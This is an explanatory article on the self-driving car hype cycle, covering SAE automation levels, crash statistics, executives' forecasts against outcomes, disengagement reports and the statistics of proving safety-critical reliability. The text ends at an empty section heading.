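# The self-driving car hype cycle and the reliability needed to automate safety-critical tasks

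## How automated driving works and how its safety is counted

Automated driving uses sensors and software to do some or all of the driving in a road vehicle. Carmakers have sold partial versions for years, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Fully automated cars, with nobody at the wheel, carry paying passengers in a limited set of cities. The best-known operator is Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project. It opened a public taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026).

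Companies had promised far more, far sooner, and people often call the episode a hype cycle. The term comes from Gartner, an American research and consulting firm, whose analysts draw expectations of a new technology as a curve over time. Expectations climb to a peak after an early breakthrough, collapse when products disappoint, and later recover to a realistic level. The curve does not predict dates or guarantee a recovery, though Gartner's analysts separately publish estimates of how long a technology still needs. Expectations are also a poor guide to whether anyone can safely leave a car to drive unsupervised, which depends on which job the car has taken over and how often it fails at it.

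### Who must watch the road

SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes the scale that most regulators and companies use. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5. The main distinction between levels is whether the human or the system must watch the road. SAE's chart uses two colours to separate technology that needs human supervision from technology that does not, according to Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart*.

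| Level | SAE's name | Who watches the road | Who copes when the system cannot continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Ordinary car, with or without emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver | Driver | Cruise control that keeps a set gap |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Steering and speed control together on a highway |
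| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | A person who must take over on request | Traffic-jam feature on a freeway |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System, within set limits | System | Driverless taxi in part of a city |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System, everywhere | System | None in service |

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (iTeh Standards), the edition SAE wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, divides driving into the subtasks of steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. A level 1 feature takes over steering or speed. A level 2 feature takes over both but has only a limited ability to detect and respond to objects, so the driver has to do the rest, and still counts as the driver after looking away. From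 here on "driver assistance" means level 2, although SAE uses the phrase as its title for level 1.

At level 3, the system monitors the road, but a person must stay ready to take over, and the car keeps driving for at least several seconds after requesting a takeover. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* sorts trips by what the person may have to do, and two of its categories separate levels 3 and 4 better than the official names do. At level 3, the person must drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety", whereas at level 4 the prompt is only "in order to reach your destination". A level 4 car is designed so that, if the person has fallen asleep, the worst outcome is that it parks short of its destination.

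A level describes the role that designers intended a system to have, so a prototype that crashes often can still be level 4. The level applies to the feature in use rather than the whole car, so one car might offer level 2 on the highway and level 4 in a car park. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role.

Driverless operation is narrower than level 4. It means that no human driver is in the vehicle and nobody on board has to be ready to take over driving, so a level 4 car being tested with a supervising human in the front seat does not qualify. Waymo calls its driverless miles "rider-only", though Teoh and colleagues point out that in many cases the cars had no rider either.

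Level 4 systems work only in the places, on the roads, at the speeds and in the weather for which the company designed them. Engineers call these limits the "operational design domain". A taxi might be limited to surface streets in one mapped city centre, in any weather short of heavy snow. When the car reaches the edge of its limits, or something breaks, it needs a fallback. In a good fallback, such as the example in the iTeh Standards text, the car turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. The same text also allows the car to stop in its current path of travel, which lowers the risk of a crash but may leave the car standing in a lane open to traffic.

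Companies also use remote staff, whom passengers seldom see. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere sends the car advice or confirmation while the car steers itself. SAE's 2021 revision added definitions for both this and remote driving, in which the distant person operates the controls, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Waymo has explained that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but may occasionally "request a confirmation check" first. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who quotes that explanation, takes it to mean that a person looks at the car's camera images and tells it what to do. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that "self-driving" originally ruled out both a driver on board and a remote driver giving control inputs. Remote assistance only just meets that definition. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide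 whether these services ever make money. Outsiders have trouble measuring that rate because the US government's crash database uses the same code for remote assistance and remote driving.

### From sensors to steering

Most accounts divide a driving system into five steps. Suppose a car is coming up behind a cyclist, and a parked van blocks the cyclist's lane ahead.

1. **Sensors** gather raw data. Cameras pick up colour and shape, which the car needs for reading signs and signals, but they do badly in the dark. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections: a pulse that returns after a fifth of a millionth of a second has bounced off something about 30 metres away. Radar does the same with radio waves. It gives a coarser picture, but it measures speed directly and copes better with rain and fog. Ultrasound covers the last few metres. Not every maker fits all four.
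2. **Detection and classification** turn that data into a list of objects, each with a position, a label and a score: "cyclist, 0.97", "parked vehicle, 0.99". Neural networks, which learn from large numbers of labelled examples, do this work. Engineers often call the first two steps together "perception".
3. **Prediction** estimates where each object will go next. The cyclist will probably swing out around the van and might brake instead, so the system keeps both paths open and gives each a probability.
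4. **Planning** chooses what the car itself will do. It could slow and let the cyclist out, or overtake with a wide gap if the oncoming lane is clear.
5. **Control** converts the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure.

The loop repeats many times a second. Each step relies on the output of the step before, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical car approaching a crosswalk at night. Poor light and a partly blocked view lower the classifier's confidence, and the system cannot determine whether the object near its path is a pedestrian, a fixed object or something unknown. The car responds late and nearly hits the object. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 44 feet, or about three car lengths, during a one-second delay.

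Newer systems learn several of these steps together. In older systems, engineers build and train each part separately and connect the parts through lists of labelled objects. In newer ones, a large network learns from recorded driving to perform most or all of the steps that turn sensor data into a planned path. Engineers call the design "end-to-end" when the network performs all of them. The planner can then use details that a list of labels omits, such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder, but failures are harder to trace. After a crash, engineers can often find the step that went wrong in an older system, whereas a single network may hold no clear record of how it classified the cyclist, if it did so at all. Many designs combine the two approaches by keeping a readable list of objects alongside the learned path.

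### Crashes per mile

A fleet that drives more will crash more, so safety researchers divide the number of crashes or deaths by the distance driven. They usually count crashes of all kinds per million miles and deaths, which are rarer, per 100 million vehicle miles. The inverse, the average number of miles per crash or death, is easier to picture.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, publishes national figures on traffic deaths and crashes. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, which is one death for every 91 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives a lower rate for the first half of 2026, 1.02 per 100 million miles, or one death for every 98 million.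 The full-year rate is the safer one to use because the second half of a year is usually deadlier than the first. The most recent count of police-reported crashes, in NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), is about 6.18 million over 3.29 trillion miles.

| What happened, United States | Period | Rate | One per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | January to June 2026 | 1.02 per 100 million miles | 98 million miles |
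| Death | 2025 | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 91 million miles |
| Police-reported crash with injury | 2024 | 0.51 per million miles | 2 million miles |
| Police-reported crash | 2024 | 1.88 per million miles | 533,000 miles |
| Vehicle in a police-reported crash | 2024 | 3.32 per million miles | 301,000 miles |
| Crash, including unreported ones | 2024 | 3.98 per million miles | 251,000 miles |

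The two rows on police-reported crashes and the vehicles in them are easy to confuse. When two cars collide, the police record one crash involving two vehicles. A company that tallies its own fleet's crashes is counting vehicles, so the matching human figure is one per 301,000 miles. Comparing the fleet with the figure of one per 533,000 miles makes human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

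The last row uses an estimate by the National Safety Council, a non-profit, of 13.1 million crashes in 2024, more than double the number in police files. Some drivers exchange phone numbers after a minor crash and never call the police. Teoh and colleagues cite a study for NHTSA, *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), which found that over half of all US crashes in 2019, and about a third of those that injured someone, were not reported to police.

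Federal rules introduced in 2021 required operators of automated fleets to report any physical contact, while a human driver typically has to report only damage above about $1,000. In a paper published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh and colleagues reviewed reports on 736 crashes of level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police about only 22% of them. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective, but even with a generous margin for error, most of the crashes are of a kind that human crash statistics leave out. In June 2025, NHTSA moved its reporting threshold closer to the police standard.

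There is also no national rule requiring operators to publish their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but other companies release little or nothing, so their crash counts can't be converted into crashes per mile.

A fair comparison with human drivers uses similar roads, but the national average combines very different ones. In 2025 the death rate ranged from 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The average also includes drunk drivers, and crashes involving at least one of them accounted for 30% of deaths in 2024. The national figures give only a sense of scale for a taxi fleet that stays on city streets. Waymo's own comparisons use human crash rates from the cities where it operates.

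### Reliability, confident error and calibration

Crash rates are one way to express reliability, which means how rarely a system fails over a stated amount of use. Reliability is different from how hard a task the system can manage at its best. A car that makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles, on average, would complete about 98% of 20-mile demonstrations without one, which would impress journalists riding in it. But an owner who drives it 12,000 miles a year would experience a serious mistake about once a month.

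How much harm a mistake does depends partly on whether the system gives any warning of it. In the crosswalk case the classifier's score was low, and a sensible planner can respond to a low score by braking early. If the classifier had instead labelled the pedestrian "signpost, 0.99", later stages of the system would have had no reason to slow the car. Such a mistake is called a confident error, meaning a wrong output with no sign, or a false sign, of how unsure the system should be. Neural networks are prone to these errors. Chen and colleagues cite 2015 work by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showing that small additions to an input can make a network err with high confidence. Other researchers later used small additions to a real stop sign to make a network read it as a speed limit sign.

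A classifier is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it labels 1,000 objects "pedestrian", each with a score of 0.90. If about 900 of them are pedestrians, the scores are well calibrated at that level. If only 700 are, the classifier is overconfident. Scores that are well calibrated on average can still be poorly calibrated in particular conditions. Suppose 800 of the objects appeared by day and 200 at night, and the label was right for 760 of the daytime objects and 140 of the nighttime ones. The total is exactly 900, so the scores look perfect overall, but at the same stated confidence of 90%, the classifier was right 95% of the time by day and 70% of the time at night.

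## Races, prototypes and promised dates, 2004 to 2017

The first automated cars to attract wide public attention had to complete one course on one day, which tests a machine's best performance more than how rarely it fails. By 2002, the US military had funded more than a decade of research on driverless ground vehicles and had "only a few slow and clumsy prototypes" to show for it, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. So the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million to the first team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of desert in under ten hours with nobody aboard.

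### The DARPA races

Fifteen self-driving vehicles started a race near Barstow, California, on 13 March 2004. None finished, and the best covered 7.5 miles, according to DARPA (2014). The agency announced a second race the next day and later doubled the prize. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, averaging about 19 miles an hour. The longest distance completed had risen from 7.5 to 132 miles in nineteen months, and it is easy to see why observers expected rapid progress to continue.

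The third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, added traffic. Eighty-nine teams applied, 11 reached the final on a former air base in Victorville, California, and six finished. First prize went to Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon University, with Stanford second and Virginia Tech third, as Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reported. (An archived page from DARPA has Stanford's car crossing the line first, and a later one from DARPA has Boss. The cars started one by one, so the order at the line did not settle the race.)

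The course was easier than a city, with no pedestrians or traffic lights. Teams got a map two days ahead, but received the list of checkpoints only five minutes before the start. Professional drivers in 30 cars with safety cages provided the traffic, and a chase vehicle with an emergency stop followed every robot. Even so, almost half the field was out by mid-morning, and officials halted one truck moments before it drove into a building. If failures came at a steady rate, losing five of 11 cars over about 60 miles works out to roughly one race-ending failure every 100 miles.

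DARPA wrote afterwards that the finishers had proved autonomous urban driving "could become a reality". That seems fair, but the result was no basis for predicting when it would happen.

### Google and its rivals

Google started a self-driving car project in January 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired Chris Urmson, Carnegie Mellon's technical lead. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, set the engineers a target of driving ten 100-mile routes in California without a human touching the controls. The team had finished all ten by the autumn of 2010. Google then announced the project and said that its cars had covered 140,000 miles with a person at the wheel.

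Other companies followed within a few years. Uber hired about 40 people from a Carnegie Mellon robotics centre in 2015 and was carrying passengers in Pittsburgh by September 2016, with employees in the driver's seat. General Motors (GM) invested $500 million in Uber's rival Lyft in January 2016 and bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, two months later. Ford committed $1 billion to another start-up, Argo AI, in February 2017. Tesla, the electric carmaker, released a driver assistance system called Autopilot in October 2015. A year later it began selling an option called "Full Self-Driving", promising that future software would make the car drive itself.

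### The forecasts and how they turned out

Executives predicted when self-driving cars would arrive. Rodney Brooks keeps a slide of 20 such forecasts as they stood in March 2017. He reported that by the start of 2026, 18 of them had fallen due and none had come true. The selection below includes some of those forecasts, along with later ones and some by sceptics. A forecast counts as met only if the predicted event happened by the date and to the extent promised. Unlike in Brooks's assessment, a taxi counts as driverless here even if remote staff can advise it.

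| Speaker | When | Claim | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | Sept 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within years you can "count on one hand" | 2017 | Partly met: selected Phoenix residents rode from April 2017, with an employee at the wheel |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Sept 2013 | Cars will drive "90 percent of miles" themselves | 2016 | Missed |
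| Daimler's chairman | 2014 | Fully autonomous vehicles could be ready | 2025 | Missed |
| Chris Urmson, Google | March 2015 | His son, then 11, will not need a driving licence | Late 2019 | Missed |
| Google | Dec 2015 | Hopes to commercialise its driverless technology | 2020 | Met, in part of the Phoenix area |
| Musk | Dec 2015 | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Dec 2017 | Missed |
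| Musk | Jan 2016 | Owners will summon a car from across the country | Jan 2018 | Missed |
| Urmson | March 2016 | About three years in some places, up to thirty in others | 2019 and 2046 | First part roughly right, second part open |
| Mark Fields, Ford | Aug 2016 | A ride-sharing car with no steering wheel or pedals, in high volume | 2021 | Missed |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | Sept 2016 | Autonomous cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed |
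| Zimmer | Sept 2016 | Private car ownership will "all-but end" in major US cities | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | Oct 2016 | Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | Dec 2017 | Missed |
| GM | Nov 2017 | A commercial robotaxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Missed: Cruise opened to the public in 2022 |
| Rodney Brooks | Jan 2018 | No driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before this date | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years |
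| Brooks | Jan 2018 | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before this date | 2028 | Open, very likely right |
| Musk | April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Missed |
| Musk | Jan 2025 | A paid, unsupervised taxi service in Austin | June 2025 | Partly met: it opened with a safety monitor in the front seat |
| Musk | July 2025 | Autonomous ride-hailing for about half the US population | Dec 2025 | Missed |
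| Musk | Jan 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in "dozens of major cities" | Dec 2026 | Eight cities with a few weeks left |
| Musk | Dec 2026 | Driverless operation "everywhere on Earth" | Dec 2027 | Open |

Google's hope for 2020, mentioned in passing in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015), is the only one of these targets that was clearly met on time. It was also the least specific, and a small service in one area was enough to meet it. GM also promised only a taxi service, but delivered it three years late. The promises that involved every road, or the end of car ownership, are still far from being met.

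Musk made many forecasts, and their time horizon hardly moved. In September 2014 he thought the technology was five or six years off. Fifteen months later he told Korosec that it was two years off, and that Tesla had "all the pieces" and only needed to refine them. He expected regulatory approval to take at least another year after that, and five or more in some places. The forecast for the technology itself was still wrong, since Tesla had no such car to show regulators at the end of 2017.

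Musk's promised drive across America slipped in the same way. In January 2016 he tweeted that it was "~2 years" away, in a tweet that Fortune (2022) reprinted. That October he moved a demonstration drive up to the end of 2017, and well into 2017 he said it was still planned. In February 2018 he said it was three months away, "six months at the outside", according to CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* (2025).

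The newest promised dates come from Tesla. On 21 October 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who runs AI at the company, told investors that customers' own cars would start driving unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, pointed out that they would do so only as part of Tesla's taxi fleet and inside the zones where that fleet already works. Six weeks later Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's driverless systems would work everywhere on Earth in 2027. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, notes that this was a personal forecast and not company guidance. The German report in dpa-AFX's *Musk* (2026) presents it as a claim about what the cars will be able to do, which will be hard to check in any country that forbids driverless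 operation.

A well-calibrated forecaster who is 99% confident should be wrong about one time in a hundred. Musk has seldom given a percentage, but in February 2019 he said full self-driving by the end of that year was "not a question mark", and Tesla missed that deadline. He has kept his smaller, nearer-term promises more reliably. A Tesla drove itself from the factory to a buyer in June 2025, by the date he had given, and production of the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, began roughly on time in 2026, though slowly.

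### Scoring the sceptics

Some people in the field were more careful. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to level 5, driving anywhere without a human, and nobody has reached it since. Urmson told an audience in Texas in March 2016 that the answer to "three years or thirty?" was a bit of both. He expected the cars to appear first where the weather was good and the roads easy, and then to spread. Google's project, which became Waymo, followed almost exactly that path, starting in the suburbs of Phoenix. But a range of three to thirty years fits almost any outcome, and a year earlier Urmson had said his team was committed to keeping his son from needing a licence.

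Brooks was bolder, publishing a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promising to score them every year until 2050. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) wrote that he did this because people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it can work. Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given date. Brooks (2020) recalled that he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee responded to Musk's promise of a million robotaxis for 2020 by agreeing to eat every one on the road at the end of that year.

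His worst miss on cars was predicting that taxis able to pick people up and drop them off wherever they like, even within a limited area, would arrive no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's taxis in San Francisco gave riders much the same experience, "8 years earlier than I predicted", but he declined to count them because people elsewhere help the cars. Some readers think he is changing the rules in his own favour, and their view has some support. His 2018 prediction did not mention remote help. He added in January 2019 that "driverless" also excludes a human operating the car remotely, but Waymo says its remote staff advise the cars and do not operate them.

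The word "arbitrary" gives him a better defence, because Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him at his own door, as any human taxi driver would. His critics also have trouble showing that remote help is rary, because the companies don't publish how often it happens. But members of the public use the service every day to cross San Francisco, and it is close enough to what he said would not exist that a strict marker should call his prediction wrong.

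In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, Brooks relaxed the test for his 50-city prediction to count services with remote help, which makes the prediction easier to refute. He thinks it will hold anyway, since Waymo was in five major cities in 2025, planned ten for 2026 and would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. His record is slightly inconsistent on the first restricted driverless taxi service in a major city, which his 2020 table puts no earlier than 2022 and his 2026 tables no earlier than 2021. Both dates hold if San Francisco's 2022 services were the first, but not if Waymo's 2020 service around Phoenix counts.

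The form of Brooks's predictions matters more than any of this. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the thing arrives before the date. In January 2024 Brooks marked as correct his prediction about special lanes where cars communicate with each other and drive closer together, while noting that nobody planned to build one. Because nearly everything in the field runs late, someone who bets only against early arrival will often be right. Brooks deserves credit for seeing in 2018 that this was the bet to make, though probably less than his marked tables suggest.

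### What a good demonstration can hide

Simple arithmetic supports Brooks's point about demonstrations. If a car fails at random, at a steady rate of once every *m* miles on average, the chance that it drives *d* miles without a failure is e to the power −*d*/*m*. For a car that fails once per 1,000 miles and a 20-mile demonstration, the exponent is −0.02, which gives the 98% figure cited earlier.

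| Average miles between failures | Clean 20-mile demonstration | Clean year of 12,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | Practically never |
| 1,000 | 98% | About 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 30% |
| 301,000 (human drivers, police-reported crashes) | 99.99% | 96% |

A journalist would have to take 50 such rides, on average, to see the car in the second row fail once. If every failure would have caused a police-reported crash without someone to intervene, that car would crash about 300 times as often as a human driver. Many failures would not cause a crash, so the true gap is smaller, but the car would match human drivers only if no more than about one failure in 300 did.

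This also assumes a route drawn at random, but companies choose the route, the hour and the weather, and they can practise. Google's ten 100-mile routes were a serious engineering test, but each needed only one clean run. A car that failed once every 100 miles on average would complete a given route on 37% of attempts, so a team would need about three tries per route.

Musk understood this. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," he told Korosec in December 2015. The hacker George Hotz, who had built a self-driving car in his garage, had proposed a bet that his system could keep a car in its lane along Interstate 405. Musk declined because he suspected that Hotz could make the system work on one stretch of road but doubted that it would work on all the others.

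Ten months later Tesla published a video of a Model X driving itself from a house to the company's headquarters and then parking. According to the opening caption, the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and was "not doing anything". In 2022 Elluswamy, then Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how Tesla made the video when he testified in a lawsuit over a driver's death. Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023. The team had chosen the route, from Menlo Park to Palo Alto, and mapped it in three dimensions beforehand. Customers' cars did not use such maps. Test drivers had taken over during earlier runs, and the car once hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park with nobody inside. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could buy in 2016.

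The caption would be misleading even if every part of that defence were true. Bloomberg later published emails in which Musk told staff that it was fine to hard-code parts of the demonstration and that he would present it as what the car *would* be able to do, but the caption was in the present tense. Tesla's filing with California for that autumn gives a better idea of the system's condition. Tesla reported 550 miles of autonomous testing, in which the human driver or the software ended automated driving 182 times, or about once every three miles.

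### Better vision, more money and a looser word

Some of the optimism was based on real progress in machine vision. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best network's error rate was below 4%, slightly better than that of a person who had practised the task. Brooks writes that these networks "unexpectedly crushed many other approaches". People who had spent their careers watching computers fail to recognise cyclists had good reason to become more optimistic.

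They seem to have underrated how much harder it is to cope with what things do next than to recognise them. In the 2015 interview, Musk said that learning to recognise stop signs and pedestrians was relatively easy, and that unpredictable drivers, roads and conditions were harder. He spoke of "8 billion corner cases". He was right about which part was harder, but he expected it to take two years.

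Companies also had financial reasons to promise early dates. Only a few hundred people had experience building self-driving cars, many of them from the DARPA teams, and every company wanted to hire them. A chief executive who said "2035" in 2016 would have had trouble hiring engineers or explaining to investors why a rival had said "2021". Tesla was also selling its self-driving option to customers, at first for $3,000 on top of the $5,000 driver assistance package, and the option's value depended on when the cars would be able to drive themselves. Missing a promised date had few legal consequences, at least at first. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed an investors' lawsuit over Musk's statements, after Tesla argued that they were vague corporate optimism that no investor should rely on.

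The meaning of "self-driving car" has also changed. When these forecasts began, Brooks recalls, it meant a car that a family might own and send anywhere. Today people mostly mean a taxi that works in part of a city. The technical definitions changed too. In 2015 the US road safety regulator used its own scale, whose top level, level 4, meant that the car drove itself for an entire trip. Musk was promising that level, with the added condition that the car should crash less often than a person. Under the SAE scale that replaced it, a level 4 car can be limited to a few mapped districts. Someone could therefore forecast the older kind of car in 2015, deliver the newer kind in 2020 and believe the forecast had come true.

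Tesla's product has kept its name in most of the world, although the version on general sale still needs a driver who watches the road. In China, Tesla has renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" and kept the price at 64,000 yuan, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). Musk said in January 2026 that he expected China to approve it in February. In December he was hoping for approval that month.

### Why disengagement counts misled

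Companies had promised so many dates that outsiders wanted a way to measure their actual progress, and California's test reports seemed to provide one. From 2014 the state required companies testing with a human at the wheel to report every disengagement, meaning each time the technology failed and handed back control or the driver had to take over for safety. Every winter, journalists divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and published rankings of the companies.

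Google's first report covered the period to November 2015 and listed 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles, or 0.8 per 1,000 miles. The next year's rate was 0.2. A fourfold improvement in a year looks like a trend that would lead to a driverless car by 2020.

The phrase "for safety" is open to interpretation. Google explained in the first report that its drivers took over many thousands of times a year, and that it regarded the vast majority as routine. To decide which ones to report, it simulated what the car would have done if left alone. This is sensible engineering, but the count then depends on the company's own judgement, and another company may judge differently. A car that was about to hit a pedestrian also counts the same as one whose sensor dropped out on an empty road. A company can improve its figure by testing on quieter streets or, dangerously, by telling its drivers to wait a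 little longer before they take over.

A very high disengagement rate, such as Tesla's 182 disengagements in 550 miles, is informative, but low rates are much harder to interpret. In 2024 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported about 28,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo about 10,000, although Waymo was running a far larger public service and Zoox had barely begun. The reports cover only testing with a driver on board, so they left out Waymo's driverless cars, the best-proven part of its fleet.

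Disengagement counts also leave out remote assistance. Cruise reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles for 2022, or one every 96,000 miles. The following year, its chief executive confirmed that its driverless cars had been getting help from remote staff every four or five miles.

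## Why driving needs far more reliability than conversation, and how hard that is to prove

Disengagements are a poor measure of harm, so the obvious alternative is to drive a long way and count the deaths and injuries. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles a driverless fleet would need to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The 2013 rate for human driving, which the study used as its benchmark, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By 2016, Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles.

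### The arithmetic of a clean record

The simplest test is a long run with no deaths at all. Let *R* be the chance of a death in any one mile. As with the demonstration rides, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is very nearly e to the power −*nR*. The run must be so long that a fleet with a death rate of *R* or worse would be unlikely to get through it. For a confidence level *C*, that means setting the chance of a clean run to 1 − *C* and solving for *n*:

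*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a fleet worse than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of passing, not that a fleet which passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Fleets safer than human drivers would also often fail. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would pass 5% of the time, one twice as safe 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe 74% of the time. So most fleets that are only somewhat better than human drivers will have a death during the test, and their owners will need a different calculation.

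Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%. They also calculated how many miles it would need to have an 80% chance of showing that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower.

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
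| Clean run showing a rate no higher than that | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate of a similar rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Proof of improvement when the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last two rows are much larger because counts of rare events vary by chance. If a fleet is expected to have *x* deaths over some distance, the actual count will typically differ from *x* by about the square root of *x*. For 96 deaths, the square root is about 10, and the 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, or 20% of the total. To reach that margin, a fleet has to drive far enough to have 96 deaths, which at the human rate is 8.8 billion miles. Halving the margin takes four times as many miles.

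Chance variation also makes a small improvement hard to prove. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 43. A gap of 11 is only just large enough to rule out luck, and the safer fleet would have a 50% chance of showing one that big. Raising that chance to 80% would take the 11 billion miles in the table, or about 500 years of driving for the hundred cars. If the fleet were only 5% safer, proving it would take 215 billion miles. Large improvements are much easier to prove. Showing that a fleet had halved the death rate would take between one and two billion miles, depending on the approximation used.

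These figures are the best case, because they assume that the human death rate is fixed and known, that every mile is equally informative, and that neither the car nor its surroundings change. The death rate actually fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, argued in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that such calculations are still useful because checking a safety claim under ideal conditions reveals how overoptimistic it is. Strigini added that people still claim great safety on far too little evidence.

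### What aviation researchers already knew

Strigini had been making this argument for more than twenty years. In 1993, two pairs of researchers published papers on the same problem in aircraft and other systems where a software failure can kill people.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a controller whose allowed probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Its average time to failure is then ten billion hours. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years, on average, to produce one failure, which is too few to estimate the failure rate with any accuracy.

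Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how confident an observer with no earlier opinion of a system should be after seeing it run without failing. If it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of another 10,000.

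Both pairs also examined the usual shortcuts, one of which is to fix faults as they are found and extrapolate from the improvement. But testing finds the common faults early, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program's debugging record and estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take 340,000 years.

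Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing also can't easily show that versions are independent. If two of them failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely miss it.

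Driving is a somewhat easier case. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the American death rate for 2025 works out to one death in about 3 million hours. Butler and Finelli consider testing impractical beyond one failure in 10 million hours, so human driving falls just short of that limit. A large fleet can drive 275 million miles. But a car ten times safer than a person would be well past the limit, and measuring a car's safety takes longer the safer it is.

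In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their message after two decades. The limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone is willing to pay for, and they complained that some readers wrongly thought they had set a fixed limit.

### Numerical targets in aviation and industry

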